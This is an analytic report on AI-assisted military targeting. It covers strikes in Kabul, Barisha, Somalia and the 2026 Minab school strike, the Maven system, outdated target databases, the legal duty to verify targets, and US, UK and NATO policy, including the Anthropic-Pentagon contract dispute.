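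A command might well use the time AI saves for extra checks but publish only its strike totals, so outsiders wouldn't know about the checks. But a large supply of possible targets also puts pressure on reviewers to work quickly. Once 200 nominations are waiting, each extra minute spent on one delays the rest by a minute, and the effects of delay are easier to see than a mistake nobody has found yet.

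That pressure is weaker when the deadline depends on when the target will move. In the launcher example, the commander approved the strike at 02:41, nine minutes before staff expected the vehicle to leave. If software had saved ten minutes in finding and fixing the vehicle, the commander could have had 19 minutes, enough to ask the analyst about decoys and wait for another picture without making the launcher more likely to escape. The commander would get the extra minutes only if staff did not use them to start on the next vehicle.

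## What do investigated strikes show about where checks fail?

On 29 August 2021, American forces followed a white Toyota Corolla around Kabul by drone for about eight hours, then destroyed it with a missile. They were wrong about the driver, even though they had far longer to look than the officer who estimated signing off 80 targets an hour with Maven.

### Kabul, August 2021

American forces believed the driver, Zemari Ahmadi, was about to attack Kabul airport, where a suicide bomber had killed 13 American service members and some 170 Afghans three days earlier. Ahmadi in fact worked for an American aid organisation. The missile killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The Defense Department took responsibility and gave details in less than a month, according to Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026).

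Staff were looking for a white Corolla because intelligence reports had linked one to the expected attack, but white Corollas are very common in Kabul. Suppose the city had 100,000 cars, of which 5,000 were white Corollas and one carried a bomb. The tip would narrow the search to 5,000 cars, but each would still have only a 1 in 5,000 chance of being the right one. The rest of the evidence had to come from what Ahmadi did that day. He stopped at a building that analysts associated with Islamic State, and men loaded containers into his car. The analysts thought the containers held explosives, but they probably held water. An aid worker might do the same things on any working day, so they were weak evidence of an attack.

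Lieutenant General Sami Said, the US Air Force's inspector general, reviewed the strike and presented his findings in November 2021. He found no violation of the law of war. He blamed errors of execution combined with communication breakdowns and confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes. He also found that the video showed a child at the scene about two minutes before the launch, though he thought a viewer could easily have missed the child in real time.

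The investigator mentioned no AI recommendation in his public findings on the Kabul strike, so it is a useful baseline for strikes that did involve AI. People can misidentify a target without any software and keep building on the mistake for hours.

### Barisha and Somalia

In October 2019, software reportedly drew attention to a vehicle that people had overlooked in Barisha, a village in north-western Syria. American special forces were raiding the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, and most of their surveillance was on the compound. About 300 metres away, three farm workers were driving home from an olive press. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the conflict-monitoring group Airwars, reports that the software, Maven, detected their vehicle and the ground commander called in an attack. Helicopters killed two of the men. The third, Barakat, lost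 his right arm.

Maven's part in the strike became public only in 2026, in Manson's book. The US military rejected Barakat's claim that the strike had harmed civilians. It opened a second review after the broadcaster NPR investigated, but never released the results.

If Manson's account is right, the detector correctly identified a vehicle. Someone then had to decide who was in it, which they could hardly tell from a box on a video image. The commander would probably never have considered firing at these three men without the alert, though the same alert might have saved the raiding party if the vehicle had carried gunmen. Better detection gave the commander one more object to judge in the middle of a raid, but no more knowledge of the people inside. What else the commander knew about the vehicle is not public.

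Airwars has also compared civilian harm in Somalia before and after Maven arrived in December 2017. It counted 64 alleged American strikes before, with at least 25 civilians killed, and 153 after, with at least 79 killed. That is a rise from about 39 to 52 deaths per 100 alleged strikes. Shabibi concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm. The figures support this conclusion but do not establish that Maven increased harm.

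The main difficulty is that the rules changed at almost the same time. In March 2017 President Donald Trump exempted parts of Somalia from a policy that had required near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians. The looser rules let commanders attack where they would previously have held back. If a force made 60 strikes on isolated camps under strict rules, then 90 more near villages under looser ones, civilian deaths per strike would probably rise even if its analysts got better at identifying fighters.

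The public also does not know which of the later strikes used Maven, because the number that did remains classified. Special operators in Somalia at first disconnected the software, so it may have played no part in some of those strikes. A fair test would compare strikes with and without Maven under the same rules and in similar places, but only the military has the records needed to do this.

### The Minab school strike

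American forces hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran, on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran. The strike was not time-sensitive, because the school was a fixed building on a target list that staff had prepared in advance. It is still the most fully described case in which a force with AI-assisted targeting made a grave mistake, although most of the description comes from unnamed officials, often through several layers of press reports.

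The first air strikes of the war began at 9:45 local time, according to Amnesty International's *Amnesty's research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026). By 10:15, when Iranian state media announced that schools would close, teachers in Minab were already phoning parents to collect their children. The provincial governor said the school was struck at 10:45, while a teacher who survived put the first explosion at about 11:16. Many families had not yet arrived when the school was hit. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis, estimates that 170 to 264 pupils were in the building.

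Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* reported that weapons analysts identified the missile in video of the attack as a Tomahawk, which neither Iran nor Israel has. In March, two American officials told Turse (*Pentagon Report*, 2026) that the military's preliminary inquiry had found the United States responsible, and one blamed a "targeting error". Trump has sometimes blamed Iran and sometimes conceded that American forces may have made a mistake. The US government has not formally accepted responsibility, although Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command (CENTCOM), has said that the incident "correlated" with an American attack.

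Published death tolls for the Minab strike range from 156 to about 180. Airwars (2026) checked Iranian lists against independent sources and identified at least 157 of the dead by name. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) also attributes a figure of 157 to a United Nations mission. Human Rights Watch (2026) noted that Iranian authorities gave the New York Times a higher figure, and Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) used an even higher one.

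| Origin of the count | Deaths | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecutor of Minab County, April 2026 | 156 | 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic worker and an unborn child |
| Airwars | 157 to 168 | 123 named children, all aged 13 or younger |
| UN fact-finding mission | 157 | Relayed by EconoTimes |
| Iranian state media | 168, or 182 in another version | The second version has 168 children and 14 adults |
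| Iranian authorities, March 2026 | At least 175 | Given to the New York Times |
| Bloomberg Government, May 2026 | About 180 | No breakdown |

The two lowest figures have the best support. After DNA tests, the prosecutor announced a corrected figure of 156, down from 168, and Airwars reached nearly the same number by its own method. Many news reports still use the early totals.

### How the school stayed on the target list

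The school building once belonged to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Satellite images from 2013 show the building and the base as one compound. By 2016, a wall separated them and the school had its own entrances. An outdoor play area appears on Google Earth from 2017, according to a Washington Post analysis carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The school also had a website and was active on social media.

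The authoritative American target database, the official record of sites and their functions from which staff build strike lists, still listed the building as a military facility. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that the system behind it, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and depends heavily on people typing in changes. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) runs MIDB and is years late in replacing it with a more automated system called MARS. In 2020, the US Government Accountability Office criticised long-standing deficiencies.

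In 2019, one analyst noticed the changes at the site and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool, but the tool had no link to the target database. An American official told the Associated Press that the analyst had identified the building as a school, and that the people who developed targets never learned of this finding. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards without correcting the entry. When a reporter asked about the flaws, the DIA did not address them directly and pointed to the thorough work of its analysts.

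Iran's navy was also a low priority for the agency, which had concentrated on Iran's missiles and on China and North Korea, according to *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says* (Oman Observer, from the New York Times). An entry about a small naval base could therefore go a long time without anyone having a reason to open it. Such old entries became important when the war made Iran's navy a leading target.

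Old pictures are only part of the explanation. The New York Times reported that the imagery behind the strike was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019. By then, the wall, the separate entrances and the play area had been there for at least two years. Comparing that imagery with pictures from 2013 could have revealed the difference, but checking one picture to confirm that a building stood at the listed coordinates would not have.

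Repeated review also gives less protection than it seems to if every reviewer starts from the same record. Suppose ten sites on a target list have changed from military to civilian use. If three reviewers work from separate evidence and each catches half of the errors that reach them, one or two of the ten remain. If all three only check that the target file agrees with the database, all ten remain, because the file and the database match. As in circular reporting, the three approvals for each site all depend on the same outdated entry.

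### Warnings and approval

CENTCOM officers created the strike coordinates from outdated DIA data, according to a New York Times report cited by Human Rights Watch. Several checks should have followed. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) reported for Semafor that military lawyers scrutinise CENTCOM's standing list, and that people normally recheck each target 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they notice an anomaly, they can ask for software to compare old and new satellite images pixel by pixel. Military experts told Semafor they did not know whether anyone had requested this comparison for the Minab strike.

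It is also unclear whether CENTCOM requested vetting, which US doctrine leaves to the commander. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping vetting for strikes on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who led Project Maven, said a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He added that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do it.

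In the most serious allegation, three sources told CNN in July 2026 that senior officers ignored alerts to verify old intelligence again, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The alerts were in the platform that staff used to develop targets. Analysts had been unable to update everything before the war began. In a later CNN report, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, Cohen writes that two of the sources said the commanders acted for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets.

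If the sources are right, the software flagged the weakness in its data. It is unclear from the reports whether an alert was attached to the school's own entry or commanders received a general warning about the list. A reviewer could have responded to a specific alert by checking the school, but would not have known where to start if warned only that hundreds of entries were old.

### Human error or overreliance on AI?

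In mid-March, former military officials and others familiar with parts of the campaign told Albergotti that people were to blame. They said intelligence staff had missed changes in the satellite images and public information about the school, or had failed to enter what they knew in the database. They also said the base was a deliberate target from a list compiled over decades, whereas the military uses AI mainly to find unknown or moving targets. A week earlier, The New York Times had reported that officials investigating the strike thought new technology was an unlikely cause.

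Bloomberg's reporting in September had a different emphasis. According to Chennamkulath (2026), in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, officials familiar with the Pentagon's inquiry described a chain of failures that included outdated intelligence, a wrong classification, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems. Bloomberg also reported that Maven recommended the site as a target, according to EconoTimes. In October, Bloomberg reported that the unpublished findings included an "overreliance on AI", as Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) put it.

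These accounts conflict less than their headlines do. Semafor's sources explain how a school was listed as a naval facility, and nobody has suggested that AI made that entry. Bloomberg's sources explain why nobody caught the mistake before missiles hit the building. Bloomberg's account deserves more weight on that second point because its sources knew of a nearly complete inquiry. Semafor's sources spoke less than three weeks after the strike, and much of what they said described normal practice.

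"Overreliance" could still mean several things. Officers may have accepted Maven's recommendation without opening the images, or assumed that the software had already compared the entry with newer intelligence. Or the command may have approved more targets than its staff could check, because Maven let it assemble strikes so quickly. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, described this last kind of pressure when he told Newsweek that commanders use such systems mainly to generate as many valuable targets as possible (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*).

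The word "recommended" is just as vague. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reported that, according to senior officials, the Pentagon used Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. If Maven ranked sites from the existing records, it would have ranked the school as a naval facility. It could have done so without misidentifying anything in an image, and a perfectly calibrated detector would not have helped.

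Semafor's claim that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake depends on what data the AI receives. Software that compares images from 2013 and 2026 could well have flagged the new wall, and a program that searches the web could have found the school's website. But a language model that summarises the target database would repeat the false entry.

An older case suggests that people could have made the same mistake alone. In May 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade during NATO's campaign against Yugoslavia, killing three people. George Tenet, then director of the CIA, told Congress that analysts had put the intended target, a military supply office, at the wrong address. Several databases that should have revealed the error still listed the embassy at its former location.

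The Belgrade case shows that the false record alone is not evidence of automation bias in the Minab strike. Maven may still have played a role, because without it CENTCOM might have struck fewer sites on the first day and left the school for a later review. To establish automation bias, investigators would need to compare how closely reviewers examined targets that Maven recommended with how closely they examined targets that reached them by other routes. David Petraeus, a retired general who once led CENTCOM, has said he believes a human made the final decision. That is consistent with official policy, but it does not show what information that person had on the screen.

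### The unpublished inquiry

In March, the Pentagon opened a formal investigation into the strike on an Iranian school and planned to interview everyone involved, from planners to the personnel who carried it out, according to OPB's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026). The investigating officer, a general from outside CENTCOM, submitted a first version of the findings in April, which CENTCOM kept for further examination. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported that Cooper said in May that the work was "coming to an end", and that in July Democratic senators demanded the findings within a week.

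In October Bloomberg reported that advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told staff not to expect publication before the elections of 3 November. No news of a release had appeared by early December, so the claims about AI still rest on what officials have told reporters. A UN fact-finding mission published its conclusions in September and found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed war crimes, as Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026) reported. The mission considered the school in Minab clearly identifiable and the failure to update the database worse than negligence. The State Department said the report was not credible.

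The delay also weakened a check made after a strike. American forces normally assess damage in three stages, and staff completed the first two within a week. In the third, analysts, usually from the DIA, examine all the relevant imagery and intelligence to work out what happened. Cohen's sources said nobody had ordered this third stage by early July, and that CENTCOM let only a handful of officers see the interviews with those involved. A US official replied that the formal investigation replaced the third stage and that the two could not run at the same time. One of the sources disputed this.

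The war continued during those months, whoever is right about procedure, and staff still preparing strikes from the same database could have used the details to look for similar errors. The Kabul inquiry's findings became public in about two months, but its investigators had only one improvised strike to explain, while the failures behind Minab went back years and involved several agencies.

### What carries over to time-sensitive targets

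The Minab strike is poor evidence about the hardest parts of time-sensitive targeting, such as finding a moving target, tracking it through cloud and deciding before it leaves. The school building had stood in the same place for more than a decade, so staff could have checked recent pictures of it on any day before the war, and the check might have taken minutes. If a command failed to make such an easy check, that does not show how well it makes difficult ones.

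Fixed records do enter into fast decisions, though. In the invented launcher example, an independent reviewer's acceptance left the vehicle with odds of 0.77 to 1, or a 43 percent chance of being a launcher. Suppose it is parked beside a building that the database lists as a missile workshop, and that launchers are five times as likely as other vehicles to park at such a place:

0.77 × 5 = 3.85, which is a probability of about 79 percent

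If the workshop became a sawmill eight years ago, the multiplier has no basis. A long vehicle outside a sawmill is more likely to be a timber lorry, so the true probability is below 43 percent. The analyst has reasoned correctly from a false fact and, with ten minutes left, is unlikely to discover it. Old records may do more harm in an urgent case than in a planned one, because in an urgent case the only practical time to correct them is before the alert.

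The same applies to the no-strike list, which protects sites such as schools and hospitals. Wes Bryant, who assessed civilian harm at the Pentagon until 2025, told the Associated Press that people there knew the list was out of date and that staff cuts had stopped them from updating it. In the find step, an analyst may clear a building near a launcher because it isn't on the list, but this is weak evidence that the building isn't a protected site if the list is out of date.

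The 2019 note closely resembles the doubts that get lost at a shift handover. At Minab the doubt had to pass from one tool to another, and in Uruzgan from the screeners to the ground commander. In both cases someone had seen the fact that mattered, but it did not reach the person who approved the strike in a form that would have stopped it.

Ignored warnings are probably a problem for time-sensitive targets too, and may be a worse one. CENTCOM's commanders were under pressure to supply targets for an opening attack, but the school was a fixed target, so they would not have lost it by waiting a day. An officer with nine minutes left has a much better excuse for dismissing an alert that reads "imagery may be out of date", especially if most targets on the screen carry the same alert.

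The Kabul and Barisha strikes are closer to that officer's position. At Kabul, a team had hours of current video and misread it, so fresh imagery is not enough. At Barisha, the commander reportedly had a new detection and very little time. Neither mistake came from an old database, so a force that corrected every entry in MIDB could still make both.

### Changes after Minab

CENTCOM, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to the Maven Smart System, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). The platform can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies and inconsistencies, and help analysts judge whether a building has a military or civilian use. CENTCOM has added more open-source information, which could include a school's website, and has tightened the procedure for refreshing planned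 targets before anyone authorises a strike.

These changes address the failure at Minab fairly directly. A program that compared the database entry with a public map could have flagged the discrepancy years earlier, and some targeting experts had told the Los Angeles Times they wanted such a check. But there are no public figures on how many wrong entries the new functions find or how many false alarms they raise. The base rate of wrong entries matters here as much as the base rate does for launchers.

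Suppose a command checks 2,000 planned targets, of which 20 have become civilian sites. If the software flags 90 percent of those 20 and 10 percent of the rest, it produces 18 correct flags and 198 false ones. Checking all 216 flags at half an hour each would take 108 hours. Twenty analysts could finish in less than six hours, a small delay before a planned campaign. During a dynamic strike, the target could leave before even one half-hour check is finished.

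Pentagon officials say Maven does not select or remove targets by itself, and it cannot correct the authoritative database. When an analyst agrees with a flag, someone still has to get the official entry changed. Otherwise the old classification stays in the database for every other office to use, and may reappear when staff draw up the next list. Some defence officials and outside experts told Bloomberg they still worry about deadly errors from outdated intelligence.

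The published accounts also leave out what happens when a commander disagrees with a warning or has no time to consider it. According to CNN's sources, the targeting platform produced warnings before the war, and senior officers went ahead anyway. The summary of the new procedures does not specify whether an unresolved warning now stops a strike, or who may override it.

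## What do law and policy require of the human check?

The law of armed conflict requires the people who plan or approve an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target, whether or not software recommended it. It sets no minimum time for the check and does not list the evidence a reviewer must see. Military policies add some detail about human judgement, but the main American policy governs weapons and does not cover software such as Maven, which helps people decide what to attack.

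### Verifying a target and calling off an attack

The main written rules are in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Those who plan or decide on an attack must "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective. When choosing weapons and methods, they must also take all feasible precautions to avoid or at least minimise harm to civilians. If it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective, they must cancel or suspend the attack.

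Britain and most other NATO members are parties to the protocol. The United States signed but never ratified it, and Israel did not sign it. Both are still bound by customary law, which arises from general practice that states accept as law. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) describes the customary duties to verify targets and to cancel or suspend attacks in almost the same terms as Article 57.

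When Britain ratified the protocol in 1998, it declared that "feasible" means "practicable or practically possible" in the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. Lawyers judge a commander on the information reasonably available then. In 1948 a Nuremberg tribunal applied this test to Lothar Rendulic, a German general who had devastated northern Norway because he wrongly expected Soviet forces to pursue him. It acquitted him on that charge because it found his decision reasonable given the facts as they appeared to him. The defence is weaker if the commander could easily have found out more.

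In the invented launcher example, the duty to verify covers the half-hour before the commander approves the strike at 02:41. If a bus pulls up beside the vehicle at 02:44, anyone who can still stop the weapon, including the aircrew, may have to do so.

A warning that "imagery may be out of date" may not trigger the duty to cancel, because it does not make it apparent that a building is a school. But the duty to verify still applies, and opening a recent picture is usually feasible. If senior officers did ignore such warnings before the Minab strike, as CNN's sources alleged, they most clearly neglected the duty to verify.

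### How urgency changes what is feasible

If the launcher has raised its missile and will fire at a city within minutes, waiting ten minutes for a second drone could lead to many deaths, so that check is probably not feasible. If the vehicle is only parked, the same wait only increases the chance that it will leave. In both cases the analyst can still look at the pictures already in the system.

It is less clear whether urgency also lowers the certainty a commander needs. Michael Schmitt, a former US Air Force lawyer, and Michael Schauss argued in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting* (2019) that the required certainty depends on the context, including what the attack would achieve and whom it might harm. This fits how commanders reason, but it could excuse weak evidence whenever a target seems important enough. Additional Protocol I, by contrast, requires attackers to treat a person as a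 civilian in case of doubt. A 2023 revision of the Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* likewise directs commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise.

Some urgency comes from the command's own plans. An officer with 200 nominations in the queue is short of time even if every target is a fixed building. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) reports that non-governmental organisations fear the pace of AI-enabled operations will prevent forces from taking all feasible precautions. A command can answer that striking quickly protects its own troops, which is a legitimate military consideration, but that answer is much weaker when the target is a building that will still be there the next day.

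### Relying on a recommendation nobody can inspect

Commanders already rely on things they cannot inspect, such as reports from secret sources whose names they will never learn and radars whose signal processing few of them could explain. An experienced analyst may also recognise a launcher without being able to explain how. If testers have shown that a detector is right 94 percent of the time in similar conditions, that record may be better evidence than a fluent explanation. Where the software is more accurate than the available people, the duty to take feasible precautions could even be a reason to use it.

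The main objection is that a commander often has no such record for the particular place, sensor and target. A commander can ask an analyst what would change their mind, but may have no way to ask the software the same question. The commander will then find it difficult to notice that the facts behind a recommendation have changed, and so to cancel the attack in time. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, says in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* that conventional planning has built-in checks because it involves many people with different expertise. Software that does their work may account for the same factors, but it is almost impossible to understand how it reached a decision.

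Whether a commander's reliance on a model is reasonable probably depends more on what else the commander can check than on whether anyone can explain the model. An analyst who knows nothing about the neural network can still compare the label "launcher" with the vehicle in the picture. There is no comparable picture to check when a model predicts from hundreds of phone records that a man belongs to an armed group. The base rate also matters. In the launcher example, only 4 percent of the alerts from the wide search were right, so a commander could hardly rely on one that nobody had reviewed. The same detector's alerts at the missile depot would be a much better basis for a decision.

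In *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Armed Conflict* (2019), the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of war, accepts that AI could help commanders protect civilians by giving them better information. But it insists that legal duties rest on people, who must keep control and judgement over decisions that affect life. It also wants such decisions made at human rather than machine speed. Since 2021, it has called for new binding rules on autonomous weapons.

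Several military lawyers think existing law is enough. Charles Dunlap, a former deputy judge advocate general of the US Air Force, argued in *Accountability and Autonomous Weapons* (2016) that existing rules let states hold commanders responsible for how they use autonomous weapons. In *The Gospel, Lavender, and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2024), Schmitt treated Israel's two systems as tools that are not unlawful in themselves, so their legality depends on how people use them.

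Both camps agree that people are responsible, but they differ on whether general duties are enough to protect the working conditions people need to fulfil those duties. The lawyers have a good argument against detailed rules, since a two-minute minimum would be pointless for a difficult image and dangerous when a missile is about to launch. But a duty to do what is "feasible" gives an officer little guidance at 02:41, and outsiders rarely see the evidence needed to judge whether the officer met it.

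### Rules for weapons and rules for software that advises

The current American policy on autonomy in weapons is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Its central rule requires designers to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". People who authorise or operate these weapons must act "with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war". Relevant staff must also be able to understand and audit the technology and its data.

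However, the directive excludes "systems that are not weapon systems", and Maven does not itself launch weapons. The directive's semi-autonomous category includes homing munitions that engage only targets an operator has selected, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). Its design and testing rules therefore apply to a homing missile fired at the launcher, but not to the software that first labelled the vehicle "launcher".

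The directive does not require a human in the loop either. It defines autonomous weapons to include those that "can select and engage targets without further operator input after activation", and sets up a process for senior officials to approve them. A Pentagon official nevertheless told NOTUS that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop" (*The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*).

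"Appropriate" is deliberately flexible. A ship's crew may have seconds to stop an incoming missile, while a staff may have months to check a building. This flexibility also means that almost any level of review can pass as appropriate. When the directive came out, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, noted that the directive's phrase about human judgement had not changed and was central to the American position in United Nations talks. It saw any change to the phrase as potentially very significant (CNAS, 2023).

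British policy is broader. *JSP 936* (2024), the Ministry of Defence's directive on dependable AI, applies to military AI generally, including decision support. It implements the principles in *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), which call for "clearly defined means by which human control is exercised throughout their lifecycles". They also require relevant people to understand a system's outputs "appropriately". NATO's AI strategy (2021) also covers AI applications in general. It promises "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and states that "clear human responsibility shall apply". Neither the British principles nor the NATO strategy specifies a number of minutes or a list of evidence for the human check.

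| Rule | Does it cover decision support? | What it requires of people |
|---|---|---|
| Law of armed conflict | Yes, through the people who use it | Do everything feasible to verify the target |
| US Directive 3000.09 | No, unless it is part of a weapon system | Appropriate levels of human judgement over force |
| British principles and JSP 936 | Yes | Defined means of human control |
| NATO principles | Yes | Appropriate judgement and care, clear responsibility |

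Additional Protocol I also requires states to review new weapons, means and methods of warfare, but lawyers disagree on whether this covers targeting software. Treaty talks have concentrated on autonomous weapons. Article 36, a campaign group named after the protocol's rule on reviews, wants states to consider "AI-led targeting systems" separately.

American policy is changing to emphasise speed. In January 2026 Hegseth issued an AI strategy that aims to make the military an "AI-first" force. On 5 June President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11*, which gave Hegseth 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered yearly reviews after that. The deadline fell in early September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new text by early December. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version at the Pentagon, told NOTUS that the possible changes did not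 greatly worry him because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. He would still like Congress to write the central role of human decisions into law.

### The Anthropic dispute

Anthropic tried to limit the use of its Claude model by contract. It signed a $200 million agreement with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the court's opinion, reports that the company kept terms against using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 Hegseth ordered that AI contracts include "any lawful use" language. Anthropic refused on 26 February, and on 3 March Hegseth declared Claude a significant supply chain risk.

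The Pentagon argued that Anthropic could alter the model or its safeguards and might make the software stop working. It pointed to an Anthropic executive's questions about the use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Anthropic attributed this to a misunderstanding and denied having a remote "kill switch".

Two courts reached different results because the Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two laws. On 27 August a federal court in California set aside one designation. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other, as Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported. The judges held, by two votes to one, that the law covers a supplier who restricts a product's function, even with good motives. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had not meant the law to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement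 of restrictions". The exclusion stands for now, but Anthropic said it was considering further review.

The outcome matters more for who can impose limits than for how analysts check targets. Anthropic's terms ruled out fully autonomous weapons, but a person formally decides in Maven, and Claude worked inside Maven while those terms applied. The terms would not have given reviewers more time. The Pentagon can reasonably say that a company should not decide which lawful operations go ahead. But if suppliers cannot insist on limits, any limits must come from the military, Congress or the courts. Trump's June memorandum also discourages suppliers from insisting on limits. According to Mondaq, it tells agencies to end agreements with companies that show a "pattern of conduct" against administration policy. The memorandum, which Nguyen and Horowitz assess in *What Trump's National Security AI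 Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, places accountability in the chain of command instead of with outside regulators.

### Congress and the September hearing

The House Armed Services Committee's defence bill for 2027 would close the gap in Directive 3000.09 most directly. It would extend the policy to AI systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions on the use of force, specifically including target development and engagement recommendations. Clark called this a "big change".

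The Senate bill, as Just Security describes it, would give commanders and operators "ultimate human responsibility" when they use autonomous weapons or AI for targeting. They would have to understand the context in which a system operates and be able to supervise, intervene in or end its use of force. Staff would train to question and override its outputs. A separate bill from Senator Mark Kelly uses a similar phrase. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) describes his addition to the defence bill as a way to keep humans in authority over lethal force.

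The power to stop a weapon has limited use for an analyst whose software only makes suggestions. The analyst can always reject the software's label for a timber lorry, but may lack the time or evidence to know it is wrong. Just Security points out that the Senate proposals do not settle how much time, information and independence a reviewer needs. The proposals also focus on the final decision to use force, although AI can introduce mistakes much earlier, when staff develop and nominate targets.

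On 16 September the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body in the House of Representatives, held a hearing on military AI. Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses warned human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions. The commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) lists expert witnesses from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, two research institutes and a university, but none representing the Pentagon. The criticism was therefore not tested against an official account of how review works.

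Both chambers had already drafted their AI provisions before the hearing. On 8 December the House and Senate each released a version of the defence bill, and Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reported that they had not resolved all their differences. The AI provisions have no legal force until both chambers pass the same text and the president signs it.

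### Fewer civilian-protection staff

The Pentagon has cut the staff who help commanders meet their existing duties. Citing an unreleased Pentagon report, Turse (2026) reported in *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* that the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence shrank from 40 people in January 2025 to nine by the end of that year. The centre scrapped a database of civilian-harm records and developed an AI assistant to speed up assessments. Officials told Turse that the remaining staff may not investigate major incidents such as Minab.

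The centre was part of a programme, begun in 2022, that called for real-time mapping of where civilians are and closer analysis of risks before an attack. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) describes how the administration dismantled the programme in 2025. The centre survives partly because Congress required it by law. An official told Air & Space Forces Magazine (*Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*) that the administration wanted to close the centre but needed Congress to lift that requirement.

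When these cuts leave no specialist on shift, an officer cannot feasibly ask one whether families use a building, and a court would probably not blame the officer for that. But in 2000, a committee that reviewed NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia for the international war-crimes prosecutor wrote that a commander must "set up an effective intelligence gathering system". If responsibility begins with setting up the system, leaders cannot fully excuse a missed check by pointing to a shortage they created.

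### Who answers for a mistake

A Pentagon official told NOTUS that responsibility for the lawful use of AI "rests with the human operator and the chain of command". This rules out blaming the software but doesn't specify how much blame each person bears.

| Who | What they control | Possible failure | Difficulty in assigning blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst | The identification | Accepts a wrong label | May have had seconds and an old record |
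| Developer | The model and its screen | Conceals or misses a known weakness | Did not choose this target or the conditions of use |
| Database owner | The official entry | Leaves a former barracks on file | Far removed from the strike |
| Commander | The decision, pace and staffing | Approves without adequate checks | Relied on others' reports |

The inquiry into NATO's bombing shows how dividing work among these roles can leave no one to blame. The committee thought the aircrew who bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade bore no responsibility for being given the wrong target. It also thought that pursuing senior leaders was inappropriate, because another agency had given them the wrong information. The CIA later dismissed one officer and reprimanded several others, and the United States paid compensation.

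Criminal liability usually requires more than carelessness. Human Rights Watch notes that a serious violation is a war crime if the person acted deliberately or recklessly. A commander can also be guilty for failing to prevent or punish subordinates' crimes, but an analyst's honest mistake is not such a crime. A state can owe reparation even when no individual is guilty, and armed forces can punish negligence as a breach of duty.

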